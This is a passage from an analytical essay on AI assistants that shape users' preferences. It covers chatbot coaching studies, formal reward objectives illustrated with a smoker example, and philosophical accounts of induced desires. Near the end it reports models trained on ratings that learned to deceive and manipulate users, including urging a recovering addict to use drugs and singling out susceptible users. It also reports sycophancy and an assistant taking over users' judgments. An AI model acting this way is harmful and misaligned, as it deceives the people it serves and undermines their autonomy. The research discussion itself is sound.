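|---|---|---|
| How specific the goal was (0 to 4) | 2.15 | 3.62 |
| Quality of the plan (0 to 4) | 0.85 | 3.24 |
| Commitment to the goal (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.96 |
| Intention to act (higher is stronger) | 5.87 | 5.22 |

The drop in intention was statistically significant, but the overall effect on commitment was not. Much of the improvement in planning didn't require a language model. A scripted chatbot that only took people through the steps raised the quality of plans to 2.11, and adding a language model's feedback raised it to 3.29.

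Schimpf and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weaker intentions. People may have felt that the goal was no longer quite their own after a chatbot asked them to correct it, or they may have understood for the first time what it would involve. Committing to running at 6:30 every Tuesday in February is harder than committing to "getting fit". In the second case, the lower score would be more realistic, and an assistant shouldn't try to raise it.

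Nobody tracked what these people went on to do. Someone with a precise plan and a slightly weaker intention may well do more than someone with a vague plan and great enthusiasm. But an assistant helping the man who wants to like exercise should notice if he gets less keen as the plan gets more detailed. It could ask whether he has lost interest in exercise or only dislikes the day he planned it for.

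### An assistant that knows what you came for

None of these studies measured impulse purchases. The closest evidence for the shopper comes from an attention assistant tested by Choi and colleagues. It asks a couple of questions to clarify what a person intends to do on their computer, then checks the screen against that intention every two seconds. The assistant modestly improved how well people kept to their stated intentions.

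If the man used such an assistant for shopping, it could leave him alone while he looked for his sister's birthday present and send him a note when he got to the lamps. An ordinary website blocker can't tell the two apart. One person Choi and colleagues interviewed had to turn off a blocker to study with online videos, and then got distracted. But an assistant that reads the screen also makes mistakes, and was wrong about one time in eight on a set of recorded sessions. It would also see the man's bank details and messages unless he could keep them out of view.

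Participants rated their absorption in their work at 3.74 with the assistant, 3.34 with a simple reminder, and 2.90 when the software only recorded what they did. Absorption is a closer measure of desire than time spent off task, since people who are absorbed in something presumably don't want to be elsewhere. But it doesn't show that the distractions had become less tempting, since the shopper might stick to his sister's present all evening and still want a lamp.

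### When the help stops

Jörke and colleagues took their last measurements at the end of the four-week Bloom study, and He and colleagues took theirs while people still had access to Roby. Neither study shows what people did or wanted several months later without the chatbot.

Suppose the smoker stays off cigarettes only as long as a chatbot keeps texting her. If she asked for help to stop smoking, the chatbot is doing what she asked, though she may have to pay for it indefinitely and could relapse if the company shuts it down. If she asked to stop craving cigarettes, it hasn't done that, although she may decide that not smoking is good enough. The shopper has less reason to mind a permanent waiting period, because he never asked to stop wanting things and the wait does everything he did ask for.

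This matters most to the man who wants to like exercise. If he goes running only because Beebo will ask how it went, he doesn't yet like running. But running for that reason may lead him to like it, and four weeks is too soon to tell.

In the Bloom study, the average participant with Beebo spent about seven minutes in the app on the first day and under two and a half minutes on the last, though their activity seems to have held up fairly well. They may have needed less help, or they may have grown tired of a bee that, as one of them complained, said the same thing every time. Participants in both groups were exercising far more, but their confidence in their ability to exercise regularly didn't change, which would make sense if they credited the app. Jörke and colleagues warn that making a coach more humanlike could keep people engaged but also make them rely on it too much.

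An assistant could find out by sending fewer messages. After three months, it might suggest that the man go two weeks without messages, then ask him whether he went running and whether he missed it when he didn't. If he stopped running, it can resume the messages, and he will know that he still depends on them. This is riskier for the smoker, because one cigarette can lead to a full relapse. The assistant could instead space out its messages gradually and ask how strong her cravings were on the days without them. Some people won't want fewer messages. Several smokers who tried Aipaca wanted it to check on them more often.

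## Which preferences should an assistant be trained to satisfy?

Roby's developers wrote most of its lines, so it was unlikely to talk smokers out of wanting to quit. An assistant trained on people's ratings instead learns to do whatever they rate highly, and a smoker may rate the same conversation differently after it has changed what she wants. The assistant's developers have to decide whether to use the rating she would have given before the change or the one she gives after it.

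Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of this problem. Researchers usually describe step-by-step decisions with a Markov decision process, in which a single reward function scores everything that happens. In their dynamic-reward version, the scores depend on the person's "cognitive state", written θ. This includes anything that affects how she rates events, such as her tastes, beliefs and mood, so a smoker may be in a different state during a craving than after breakfast. Each action the assistant takes can change her situation, her cognitive state or both. The scores represent the ratings she would give if developers asked her at that moment, which may not reflect her deepest values.

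### Bob, Diana and the same four numbers

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back. Ordinary Bob rates a step with conspiracy content at −100 and a step without it at 10, and he would give the same ratings to a future in which he had become a conspiracy theorist. Once he is one, he rates a step with the content at 100 and a step without it at −100.

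Suppose the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns 20, and showing him conspiracy theories earns 0 (−100, then 100). Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, even though he didn't want this at the start.

Carroll and colleagues then give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energizes her, or leave her alone. When she is tired she rates a nudge at −100, and when she is energized she rates it at 100. Many people would be more willing to nudge Diana than to convert Bob, though Carroll and colleagues point out that nudging her may be paternalistic. But any formula that uses only the ratings and the effects of each action gives the same result for both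 cases, because the ratings and effects are identical.

The stories differ in ways that the numbers don't capture. For example, Diana may have installed the trainer because she wanted to become someone who exercises, in which case she asked for the change that the nudges produce. Bob presumably never asked anyone to make him believe in conspiracy theories.

### Whose ratings to add up

Suppose an interaction has five steps, numbered 0 to 4. At step t, xₜ is what happens and θₜ is the person's state. Her state when the interaction is over is θ₅. The rating she gives event x when she is in state θ is r(x, θ). Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers might train an assistant to pursue, and three of them are simple totals.

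- The *real-time* objective rates each event by the state she is in when it happens: r(x₀, θ₀) + r(x₁, θ₁) + … + r(x₄, θ₄). The idea is that the person living through a moment should judge it.
- The *final* objective rates everything by the state she ends up in: r(x₀, θ₅) + r(x₁, θ₅) + … + r(x₄, θ₅). This appeals to people who trust hindsight.
- The *initial* objective rates everything by the state she started in: r(x₀, θ₀) + r(x₁, θ₀) + … + r(x₄, θ₀). If her later ratings don't count, the assistant seems to have no reason to influence them.

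A plan passes the test of *unambiguous desirability* if no version of herself she could become would consider it worse than having no assistant. Formally, let V(plan, θ) be the total she would expect to give the plan if she judged all of it in state θ. The plan passes if V(plan, θ) ≥ V(doing nothing, θ) for every state θ that she could reach. If several plans pass, Carroll and colleagues rule out any that another passing plan beats in at least one state without doing worse in the rest. They call the combination ParetoUD.

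In an invented example, a reluctant smoker asks an assistant to help her quit. The assistant can help her, leave her alone, or soothe her until she is content to smoke, perhaps by telling her every evening that she is under a lot of stress and deserves a cigarette. It chooses one of these options and sticks to it for five steps.

| Her state | How she gets there | Rating of help | Rating of soothing | Rating of being left alone |
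|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | She starts here | +2 | −5 | 0 |
| Quit | Two steps of help | +6 | Not needed here | 0 |
| Contented | One step of soothing | −10 | +10 | 0 |

The three totals are as follows.

| Objective | Help | Soothing |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 2 + 2 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 22 | −5 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 35 |
| Final | 5 × 6 = 30 | 5 × 10 = 50 |
| Initial | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × −5 = −25 |

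An assistant trained on real-time or final ratings would make her happy to smoke, even though she asked for help to quit. The real-time result assumes that her ratings in different states are on the same scale, which nobody knows how to check. If people who have quit are less effusive, and her 6 after quitting is worth 11 of the points she would give as a contented smoker, then helping her quit scores higher, 37 to 35.

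Real systems resemble these objectives only loosely. Recommender systems that learn from clicks are closest to the real-time objective, since people click in whatever state they are in. Carroll and colleagues liken the usual training of chatbots to the final objective, because raters judge an answer after it may already have flattered or misled them. They also call this training short-sighted, since raters score one answer at a time. The smoker's example is therefore more relevant to an assistant trained on how satisfied people are after months of use than to one trained on ratings of single answers.

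### Why the starting point isn't a safe choice

The initial objective gives the answer she asked for, but only because the assistant met her when she was reluctant. If it had met her in the contented state, the initial totals would have been −50 for help and 50 for soothing. If she had started to regret smoking halfway through, it would have tried to soothe her back into contentment. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They give the example of a therapy chatbot whose developers learn what a man likes while he still approves of his unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot would keep encouraging those ways of thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again every few months might not help, because by then he may say he likes things as they are.

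Ignoring her later ratings does not remove every reason to change her, because an event that she rates highly now may also happen to change her. This is why the initial objective would push Derek into the poetry he would come to hate.

### When every self has a veto

Neither plan is unambiguously desirable. In her reluctant state the smoker would score soothing at −25, and in her contented state she would score help at −50, while in both she would score being left alone at 0. An assistant trained to this standard would therefore ignore her request. No mix of the two plans would pass either, because in the reluctant state she would want at least five steps of help for every two of soothing, and in the contented state she would want at least as much soothing as help.

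The objection to helping her comes from the contented state, which in this example she can enter only if the assistant soothes her. That state counts because Carroll and colleagues include every state that some plan could bring about. If the developers made the assistant incapable of soothing her, the contented state would no longer count, and helping her quit would pass, with 10 from the reluctant smoker and 30 from the one who has quit. It is odd that the case for helping someone quit should depend on whether the assistant could have done something worse.

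Carroll and colleagues admit that the test is very cautious and that often only doing nothing will pass it. They suggest that developers in this position may want to reconsider whether to build the system at all. That advice is sensible for a system that might convert Bob, but it is much harder to accept for one that smokers turn to for help, since doing nothing leaves them with a craving they asked to be rid of.

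The test can also be too lenient. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. An AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three, and since he always falls one short, he drinks two. His satisfaction with his day falls from −1 to −5. The plan still passes, because in every state he can reach he would rather drink two units than one. Carroll and colleagues say this result is hard to assess. Someone who had asked for help drinking more water might well object to the method.

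The other four objectives each change one part of the calculation.

| Objective | How it works | What happens to the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Rates events by the states she would have been in without the assistant | Help, if she would have stayed reluctant |
| Constrained real-time | Adds up real-time ratings, but bars any plan that alters how her states would have developed | Left alone |
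| Myopic | Does whatever she rates highest at each step, ignoring later ones | Help |
| Privileged | Uses the ratings of one state that the developers have chosen | Depends on their choice |

The constrained objective would have a slightly absurd result if the assistant could change plans midway. The assistant could help her for one step but would have to stop before the help worked.

The myopic objective does well here because the smoker likes being helped from the start. But quitting often feels worse before it feels better, and if she rated the first step of help at −1, a myopic assistant would leave her alone. Myopic systems can also mislead people. Clickbait gets clicks now but loses trust later, so only a system that looks ahead has an incentive to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons. For the smoker,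 however, a longer horizon is worse. Under the real-time objective, help scores higher over one step, but soothing scores higher over as few as two, by 5 to 4.

The privileged objective would work if developers could pick the right state. Researchers who want an AI to satisfy what people would want if they were wiser and better informed are in effect using this objective with an idealized state. But the dispute in the smoker's example is about which state is the right one. Carroll and colleagues prove that once developers have settled on an objective, they can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a single fixed reward function, but the proof doesn't determine which objective they should choose.

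### Adding the wish to change

Imagine two women who both enjoy every cigarette. One is content, and the other is the woman of sixty who wishes she wanted to stop. They might rate everything an assistant could do for them the same way. An assistant that used only those ratings would then treat them identically, even though only one of them wants to change.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function in their model can score what happens but not a change from one reward function to another. A wish to change shows up only indirectly, when someone gives a high rating to an action that happens to change her. The reluctant smoker's +2 for help might reflect a wish to lose her craving, or she might just like the company. They suggest that letting people rate the changes directly would represent personal autonomy better.

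In the smoker's case, this could mean subtracting 20 if she moves from reluctant to contented, since she has said she doesn't want this change. The score for soothing on the real-time objective then falls from 35 to 15, below the 22 for help. Any penalty above 13 would put help ahead.

The developers would have to set the penalty according to what she wanted beforehand. If they asked her afterward, she would be contented and would probably see nothing to penalize. The penalty would also have to be more than 20 for help to score higher than soothing on the final objective, because at 20 both score 30.

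A fixed penalty also becomes less effective the longer the assistant is with her, because each extra step adds 10 to soothing and only 6 to help. Help still scores higher over six steps, by 28 to 25, but soothing scores higher over seven, by 35 to 34. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a person with two possible states who can't return to the first after leaving it. If her average rating per step would be higher in the second state than any she could give in the first, an assistant that maximizes real-time ratings will move her there, provided it plans far enough ahead. A one-off penalty can't prevent this, because averaged over enough steps it is close to zero.

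The developers could make the penalty grow with the length of the interaction. Carroll and colleagues consider a similar idea for Bob, in which the ordinary Bob rates his conversion as low as necessary to prevent it. But they note that the converted Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and the two could keep exaggerating their ratings forever. They compare this to strategic voting, in which people misreport their preferences to get the result they want.

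The smoker's case allows a simpler answer, because only one version of her made a request. The developers could make it a rule that the assistant must not move her into a state she has asked to avoid, however much she would enjoy it. The rule would hold over any number of steps. But it would be too strict to apply to every passing wish, as Franklin and colleagues' warning about weak second-order desires suggests. A man who once said he was a bit too fond of crime novels probably wouldn't want an assistant that refused to recommend another. A penalty suits him better, because a strong enough liking can outweigh it.

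### Is she better off?

So far, the only reason for the penalty is that it produces the right answer. An economic theory of second-order preferences provides another. In *Coping Rationally with Unpreferred Preferences*, the economist David George (1998) examines people who restrict their own later choices. Other economists had explained such people as pairs of selves in conflict, much as Schelling did. George argues that this explanation justifies the restriction only when the later self has clearly lost the ability to act rationally. When the later self is perfectly rational, one self gains from the restriction and the other loses, so it isn't clear that the person has benefited.

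The smoker's three states raise the same difficulty. The contented smoker knows what she enjoys, and comparing 22 with 35 means treating her and the smoker who has quit as two separate people whose satisfaction can be added up.

George would rather think of one person with preferences about her own preferences. George (2014) explains in *Moving from the Empirically Testable to the Merely Plausible* that, on this view, a change in what someone wants can be an "unequivocal" gain or loss in well-being. Soothing harms the reluctant smoker because it gives her a preference she prefers not to have. The pleasure she then takes in smoking doesn't cancel that harm, since it comes from satisfying the unwanted preference.

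George sometimes felt better off with fewer options, although economists tend to assume that an extra option can't make anyone worse off, because people can ignore it. He suggested that people may stop wanting what they no longer see. On this account, removing an option helps someone if it changes her preferences in a way she prefers. His explanation fits a smoker who thinks less about cigarettes once they are out of the house. It fits the shopper less well, because he benefits from his waiting period even if he wants lamps as much as ever.

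In the book *Preference Pollution*, George (2001) argues that markets are bad at giving people the desires they want to have, judged by economists' own standard of efficiency. In *Unpreferred Preferences*, George (2001) attributes this failure to people's lack of recognized property rights in their own preferences. A tobacco company, for example, doesn't have to compensate a smoker for making her crave cigarettes. As a result, by people's own judgment, their preferences worsen too often and improve too seldom.

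The penalty of 20 therefore works rather like a charge on a polluter. It counts against an assistant that gives someone a desire she doesn't want, even if she pays her subscription more happily than before. Assistants could also correct part of the market's failure by giving people cheap help with desires they dislike. But they will do so reliably only if their training accounts for what people wanted to want.

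George's verdict is less clear-cut if the contented smoker's second-order desire changes along with her first-order one. She may be glad to have lost her guilt and so call the change an improvement. The verdict is then "unequivocal" only by the standard she held beforehand, and using that standard still needs a defense. The obvious defense is that she relied on the earlier standard when she asked for help, whereas she holds the later one only because the assistant disregarded her request.

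### What her wish leaves open

Even if a second-order preference always takes priority, it may not settle what the person's other preferences should be. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) models someone who must accept a new, authoritative preference and wants to keep as much of her old ranking as she can. Suppose that after dinner the smoker ranks a cigarette above gum, and gum above a walk. If she now decides to rank a walk above a cigarette, she can't keep both of her old comparisons, because together they put a cigarette above a walk.

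If she keeps "cigarette above gum", her new order is walk, cigarette, gum. If she keeps "gum above walk", the order is gum, walk, cigarette. Both orders fit her decision, but on a rainy evening when she can't go for a walk, she would smoke under the first and chew gum under the second. Haret and Wallner resolve this by ranking the comparisons, so that she gives up the one that matters less to her. An assistant could just ask her what she wants to do when it rains.

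Second-order preferences can also help when a person's judgments conflict. The economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed a cautious measure of welfare that, roughly, ranks one option above another only if the person's choices never contradict that ranking. Like unambiguous desirability, this measure often gives no answer. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* proposes refining such rankings with information about second-order preferences, which adds evidence about what people value and who they want to become.

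A similar refinement would make unambiguous desirability work in the smoker's case. She has said that she doesn't want to become a contented smoker, so the developers could leave out that state's ratings. Help then passes, with ratings of 10 and 30, and soothing still fails because the reluctant smoker rates it −25. This result doesn't depend on how long the interaction lasts or on comparing ratings from different states.

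However, this gives a person considerable power over her future selves. The woman with anorexia would disqualify the self who has recovered, although that self is probably the best judge of the illness. So developers couldn't let a wish disqualify a state when acting on the wish is likely to do grave harm. The smoker's wish raises little concern, because it would disqualify only a version of herself that enjoys cigarettes.

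### Approval from the person she has become

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. They think that because AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want, developers should control how this happens. They propose an assistant that tries to improve a person's well-being, which they take to include both how her life goes and whether she gets what she wants. Five constraints, which they call "meta-preferences", limit how the assistant may change her. But the designers choose these constraints, so the constraints aren't the person's own second-order desires in the sense that matters for a request.

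One constraint, *reflective endorsement*, limits how dissatisfied the person may be when she looks back. It requires that D(history, θ₅) ≤ ε, where D measures her dissatisfaction with everything that happened, judged from her final state θ₅, and ε is the most the designers will tolerate. D is high if she would prefer that some readily available alternative had happened.

The contented smoker's case easily satisfies this constraint. Looking back, she rates the soothing at 50, being left alone at 0 and help at −50, so she wouldn't change anything. Both the constraint and the final objective rely on the person's judgment in retrospect, so an assistant can satisfy either by changing her until she approves.

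Much depends on what "reflective" requires, and Kanwal and Tran don't specify this. If the smoker only has to say how she feels, she will say she feels fine. If she first has to learn that she asked for help and that the assistant soothed her because soothing scored better, she might be furious. Kanwal and Tran also mention judging the history over a window of time instead of the final state alone. A window that included the start would include her objection to the soothing, because she was still a reluctant smoker then. That would be close to Pettigrew's requirement that people approve of a nudge both before and after.

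The other four constraints are partly there to block manipulation of this kind, and they have mixed success.

*Inner coherence* limits the total conflict over time between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. In the smoker's case, this constraint may favor the wrong plan. Suppose she gets one point of conflict each time she is in the reluctant state, counted at the start and after each of five steps. Soothing then produces 1 point, helping her produces 2, and leaving her alone produces 6. Soothing scores lowest because talking her out of her goals ends the conflict quickly. The constraint counts against soothing only if her deeper commitments survive it, so that she enjoys smoking but still badly wants to see her grandchildren grow up.

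*Epistemic integrity* prohibits the assistant from acting in ways that are expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape what she wants. This rules out telling her that a few cigarettes a day are harmless, but not truthfully reminding her every evening that she has had a hard year and that smoking is one of her few pleasures.

*Bounded influence* is the constraint most directly aimed at manipulation. It limits how far the preferences she develops can differ from those she would have had under some baseline, such as no intervention. One version limits the total difference over the whole interaction. If the quit and contented states are each a distance of 1 from the reluctant state, the total is 5 when the assistant soothes her, because she spends five of the interaction's six points in the contented state. It is 4 when the assistant helps her, because she spends four points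 in the quit state. Only a limit set between these totals would block soothing and allow help.

Kanwal and Tran add a second limit. They describe it as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula caps how far she may be, at any given time, from where the baseline would have left her. If she would never have quit on her own, and the assistant could help her quit over two weeks or over two years, the cap blocks both plans or neither, as long as they take her equally far from the baseline.

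They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is suitable for limiting manipulation but insufficient when someone's existing preferences reflect a harm such as addiction, and that intervening may then be needed to preserve her agency. The smoker is one of these exceptions.

*Empowerment under uncertainty* requires the assistant to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. Of the five constraints, this one suits the smoker best. Someone who has quit can usually start again within minutes, but someone who smokes contentedly for another five years may find it much harder to stop. However, the constraint weakens as the assistant becomes more confident about her preferences, and a contented smoker who gives every soothing message the top rating appears to know what she wants.

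Kanwal and Tran offer this as an untested sketch and leave others to choose the distances, tolerances and baselines. The baseline matters most when someone asks for a preference to be changed. They note that designers might compare a tutoring system's influence with a human tutor's. For a smoker who has asked to quit, the natural comparison is a good stop-smoking counselor. Helping the smoker quit would then stay close to the baseline, and soothing them would be far from it.

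Choosing the counselor as the comparison assumes that quitting is the right change for her, but the developers can rely on her request instead of deciding that themselves. If she asked to cut down to Sundays with her brother, they should compare the assistant with someone who helped her do that, and an assistant that pushed her to quit altogether would exceed its limit. They can rely on her request only if the assistant did not help produce it.

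## When the assistant itself produces the request

A man who dislikes mushrooms might not mind disliking them until an assistant spends several weeks suggesting mushroom recipes and mentioning what he is missing. He then writes that he wants to like them. Another man might send the same message after wanting this for ten years. An assistant that changes preferences only on request could act on either message. The first man's message is an *induced request*, one he would not have made without the assistant's influence.

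Ashton and Franklin noticed this weakness in their own proposal that recommender systems should respect what people want to want. A system that follows this rule can still change someone's second-order desire first, and then change the first-order desire with what looks like permission. They leave open how easy this would be. A chat assistant is probably better placed to do it than a recommender, because it can ask people how they feel about their habits and answer their doubts.

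Everitt and colleagues showed that a recommender loses its incentive to change people if it serves them according to the preferences they would have had without ever using it. Developers could extend this remedy for manipulation to second-order desires by having an assistant act only on those the person would have had without it. The assistant would then leave the first man's dislike alone. But nobody can observe the life he would have led without the assistant, and the same policy would stop an assistant from acting on any wish that came out of a good conversation with it.

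### Beth and her dean

Frankfurt thought that whether a person is responsible for acting on a desire does not depend on how they came to have it. In a 2002 passage that Mele quotes in *Moral Responsibility* (2025), Frankfurt considers someone who acts on a desire he wholeheartedly supports, and concludes that "it really does not matter how he got that way", as long as the desire fits reasonably well with the rest of his mind.

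The philosopher Alfred Mele has argued against this view since the 1990s. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, retells Mele's example of two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because she has gradually come to value a life of work. Beth is less productive, so her dean has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Beth then reflects on her new devotion to philosophy and wholeheartedly approves of it. Mele thinks Beth only appears to govern herself, because the dean has taken over the direction of her life.

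Suppose Beth now asks the dean to help her stop wanting weekends off. She endorses this wish when she is calm, and it fits her values and plans, so it is hers according to Frankfurt's, Watson's and Bratman's theories. But it would be absurd for the dean to say he was only doing what she asked.

John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire's history matters. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions. Roughly, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

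- she did not resist its development when she paid attention to how it was developing, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
- her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
- her reflection was minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), a reply to Mele, Christman decided that his model should cover values and character traits as well as desires, so the model can reasonably extend to second-order desires. Beth's new values fail its test if she would have fought off the brainwashers. The case of the man with the mushrooms is less clear. If he had noticed that the assistant was putting mushrooms in nine recipes out of ten, he might have laughed and carried on, or he might have been annoyed enough to stop using it.

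One difficulty is that people sometimes resist an influence and are later grateful for it. A boy who fought his mother over every piano lesson may love playing at thirty, and it would be odd to say this love isn't really his. Mele also objects that the third condition concerns only the reflection on how the desire developed. Someone who reasoned well at twenty could be unable to reconsider at fifty. Christman told Mele that he also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present.

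By 2009 Christman had changed his question slightly, asking whether a person who reflected without distortion on how she came to have a trait would feel alienated from it and unable to accept it as part of her life story. *Assessing "non-alienation" in John Christman's conception of personal autonomy* (Quante 2012) presents Christman's theory as a response to problems in Frankfurt's. The pianist passes the newer test because he can happily tell the story of the lessons. But the test still relies on a list of things that distort reflection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory is incomplete if it declares some influences bad without explaining why those and not others.

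Mele's condition covers extreme cases. He holds, roughly, that a person is not responsible for an action if recent manipulation without her consent suddenly and radically replaced her long-held values, leaving the old ones with no power to stop her. The condition also requires that she was responsible for having the old values and that they would have kept her from even wanting to perform the action. If an assistant lowered someone's opinion of her habits over six months, the change would be too slow to meet this condition.

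Mele's condition requires only that a person's past not contain a certain kind of manipulation. He doesn't require a good history because he cannot rule out beings like Athena, an imaginary woman who magically comes into existence with a full set of beliefs and values and the ability to shed any of them. If she is possible, she could be responsible for what she does in her first moment. The same approach seems right for requests. A recent wish can be perfectly good, so an assistant shouldn't demand proof that a wish is old.

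Talbert defends something close to Frankfurt's view. Suppose Beth's new ambition leads her to injure Ann to hold back Ann's research. Beth did this for reasons she accepts, so Talbert thinks that Ann can reasonably blame her, and that asking Ann not to blame her would mean treating the injury as if a wild animal had caused it. Mele sometimes says that a manipulated person is not responsible "for a time". Talbert asks what could change later, since Beth already has an adult's understanding on the first day.

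Talbert may well be right about blame, but this doesn't help the dean. Consider a glazier who breaks a shop window at night and gets the job of replacing it in the morning. The shopkeeper's wish for a new window is entirely his own, and any other glazier could take the job with a clear conscience. The one who broke it can't justify the bill by saying that the shopkeeper asked him. Similarly, an induced request can express what the person now wants without giving the assistant that induced it permission to act. A different assistant could treat the request like any other, though if it learned where the wish came from, it should tell the person.

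### How it could happen without a dean

An assistant can lead someone to request a preference change without anyone planning it. Suppose a woman plays a farming game for about an hour most evenings. She sleeps well, sees her friends and has never worried about the game. She asks an assistant how to lay out her fields. It tells her, then asks whether she ever plays longer than she meant to. She says she sometimes does, and it replies that this can be a sign of compulsive use. Two weeks later she asks for help to stop wanting to play.

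The assistant's question was leading, because nearly everyone who enjoys something has done it for longer than they meant to. "What would you do with that time if you got it back?" would be worse, since it implies she has lost something. A question like "How do you feel about the time you spend on it?" leaves room for her to say she feels fine.

The label did more damage. The World Health Organization recognizes gaming disorder, but the diagnosis requires impaired control and serious harm to someone's life, normally over at least a year. An hour of farming after dinner does not come close to meeting those criteria. But a language model has been trained on many lists of warning signs, and it can easily apply one item without the rest of the diagnosis, even though each item is true of many healthy people.

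A company could also have a financial incentive to prompt these requests. It might test several opening messages and find that people who see "Is there anything about yourself you'd like to change?" keep their subscriptions longer. The employees who choose that message may be thinking only about subscriptions. But a user who has just decided she has a fault to work on has a new reason to come back, and the company can sell her a coaching plan.

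Training on approval could produce the same result. In an invented example, the woman rates a conversation 6 if the assistant just answers her question about the fields. If it suggests that she has a problem, she rates that conversation 4, but she returns for help and rates each later conversation 8 because the assistant seems so concerned about her. Both approaches total 12 after two conversations, but after three, suggesting a problem totals 20 and just answering totals 18. A penalty for changes she has asked to avoid wouldn't help, because it never occurred to her to ask an assistant not to make her dislike her hobby.

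Training on single answers would avoid this problem, since 6 beats 4, but it has others. In 2024 experiments, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users to get better ratings. One told a simulated user recovering from a methamphetamine addiction to take a small dose to get through the week. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, models learned to identify them and behave normally with everyone else. Filtering out bad answers during training helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

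Those models were small and are now old, and the users were programs. A milder case with real people followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI later said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

### What people let Claude decide

The best evidence from ordinary use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), which analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude over one week in December 2025. The study looked for conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their own values. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

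To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model discarded the irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of risk. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. The larger model also described what happened, and software then grouped and summarized the descriptions.

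Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of people handing over their moral judgments or their decisions were rarer, but each kind occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

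One cluster of moderate cases is especially relevant to induced requests. People asked Claude about their spending, drug and alcohol use, gaming, social media and attempts at self-improvement. Claude told them what they "should" and "must" do and set them rigid rules, without asking what they thought mattered. When it called their habits unhealthy or virtuous, they agreed, with replies like "you're right" and "I'll do it", and they often adopted its standards.

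Someone who accepts that their gaming is unhealthy has probably acquired a second-order desire, or at least the beginnings of one. But unlike the woman with the farming game, who had asked only about her fields, these people asked for Claude's verdict, with questions like "is this okay", and some may have been worried about their habits for years. Sharma and colleagues found that across all the conversations in which people handed over value judgments, nearly everyone had sought the judgment and few pushed back. They don't report how common the lifestyle cluster was, and they warn that the summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations.

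The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user expressing regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgments. This is weak evidence that value judgments were unaffected, because the method could detect a problem only if the person recognized it and mentioned it in the same conversation, and someone who had sincerely adopted Claude's opinion of her hobby would not see a problem.

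People seemed to like these conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users chose to rate, those with at least a moderate risk got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The exceptions were conversations in which people showed signs, often regret, of having acted or judged against their own values. So approval dropped when people noticed the problem, but someone with an induced wish may never notice it.

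Training won't necessarily make matters worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model like those developers use in training, meant to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over a person's judgment, collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and scored them with the model. Choosing the highest-scoring answers didn't much change how common disempowering ones were. This is a better result than the 2024 experiments would suggest, but the scoring model didn't reduce the behavior much either.

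None of these studies measured induced requests. Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether someone Claude had criticized in one conversation asked for help in another, or whether she had wanted to change before the first. To measure induced requests, researchers could recruit people who are content with a habit and randomly assign them to an assistant that brings up the habit or one that doesn't. They could count how many in each group ask for help changing within a month, then tell everyone about the experiment and see who still wants the help.

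### Drawing out a smoker's own reasons

Some counselors try to produce requests on purpose. *Motivational interviewing*, which the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed, is a way of talking with people who are undecided about a change. The counselor avoids arguing for the change, since an undecided person who hears one side of an argument tends to supply the other. A smoker whose doctor tells him to quit will often explain why he can't.

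Instead, the counselor might ask how important quitting is to him on a scale from 0 to 10. If he says 4, she asks why he didn't say 2. To answer, he has to give his own reasons for quitting, perhaps that his daughter has asthma. The counselor repeats this back, asks him to say more, and later summarizes his reasons. If she has information that might help, she asks whether he would like to hear it.

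This is gentler than telling someone he has a problem, but it isn't neutral. The counselor deliberately pays more attention to what he says in favor of quitting than to what he says against it. If she had asked why he didn't say 7, he would have listed his reasons for smoking. Miller and Rollnick recognize this, and advise counselors to stay neutral about decisions they shouldn't steer, such as whether to have a child. An assistant could use the method with an undecided smoker, but not with the 36-year-old woman who isn't sure whether she wants a baby.

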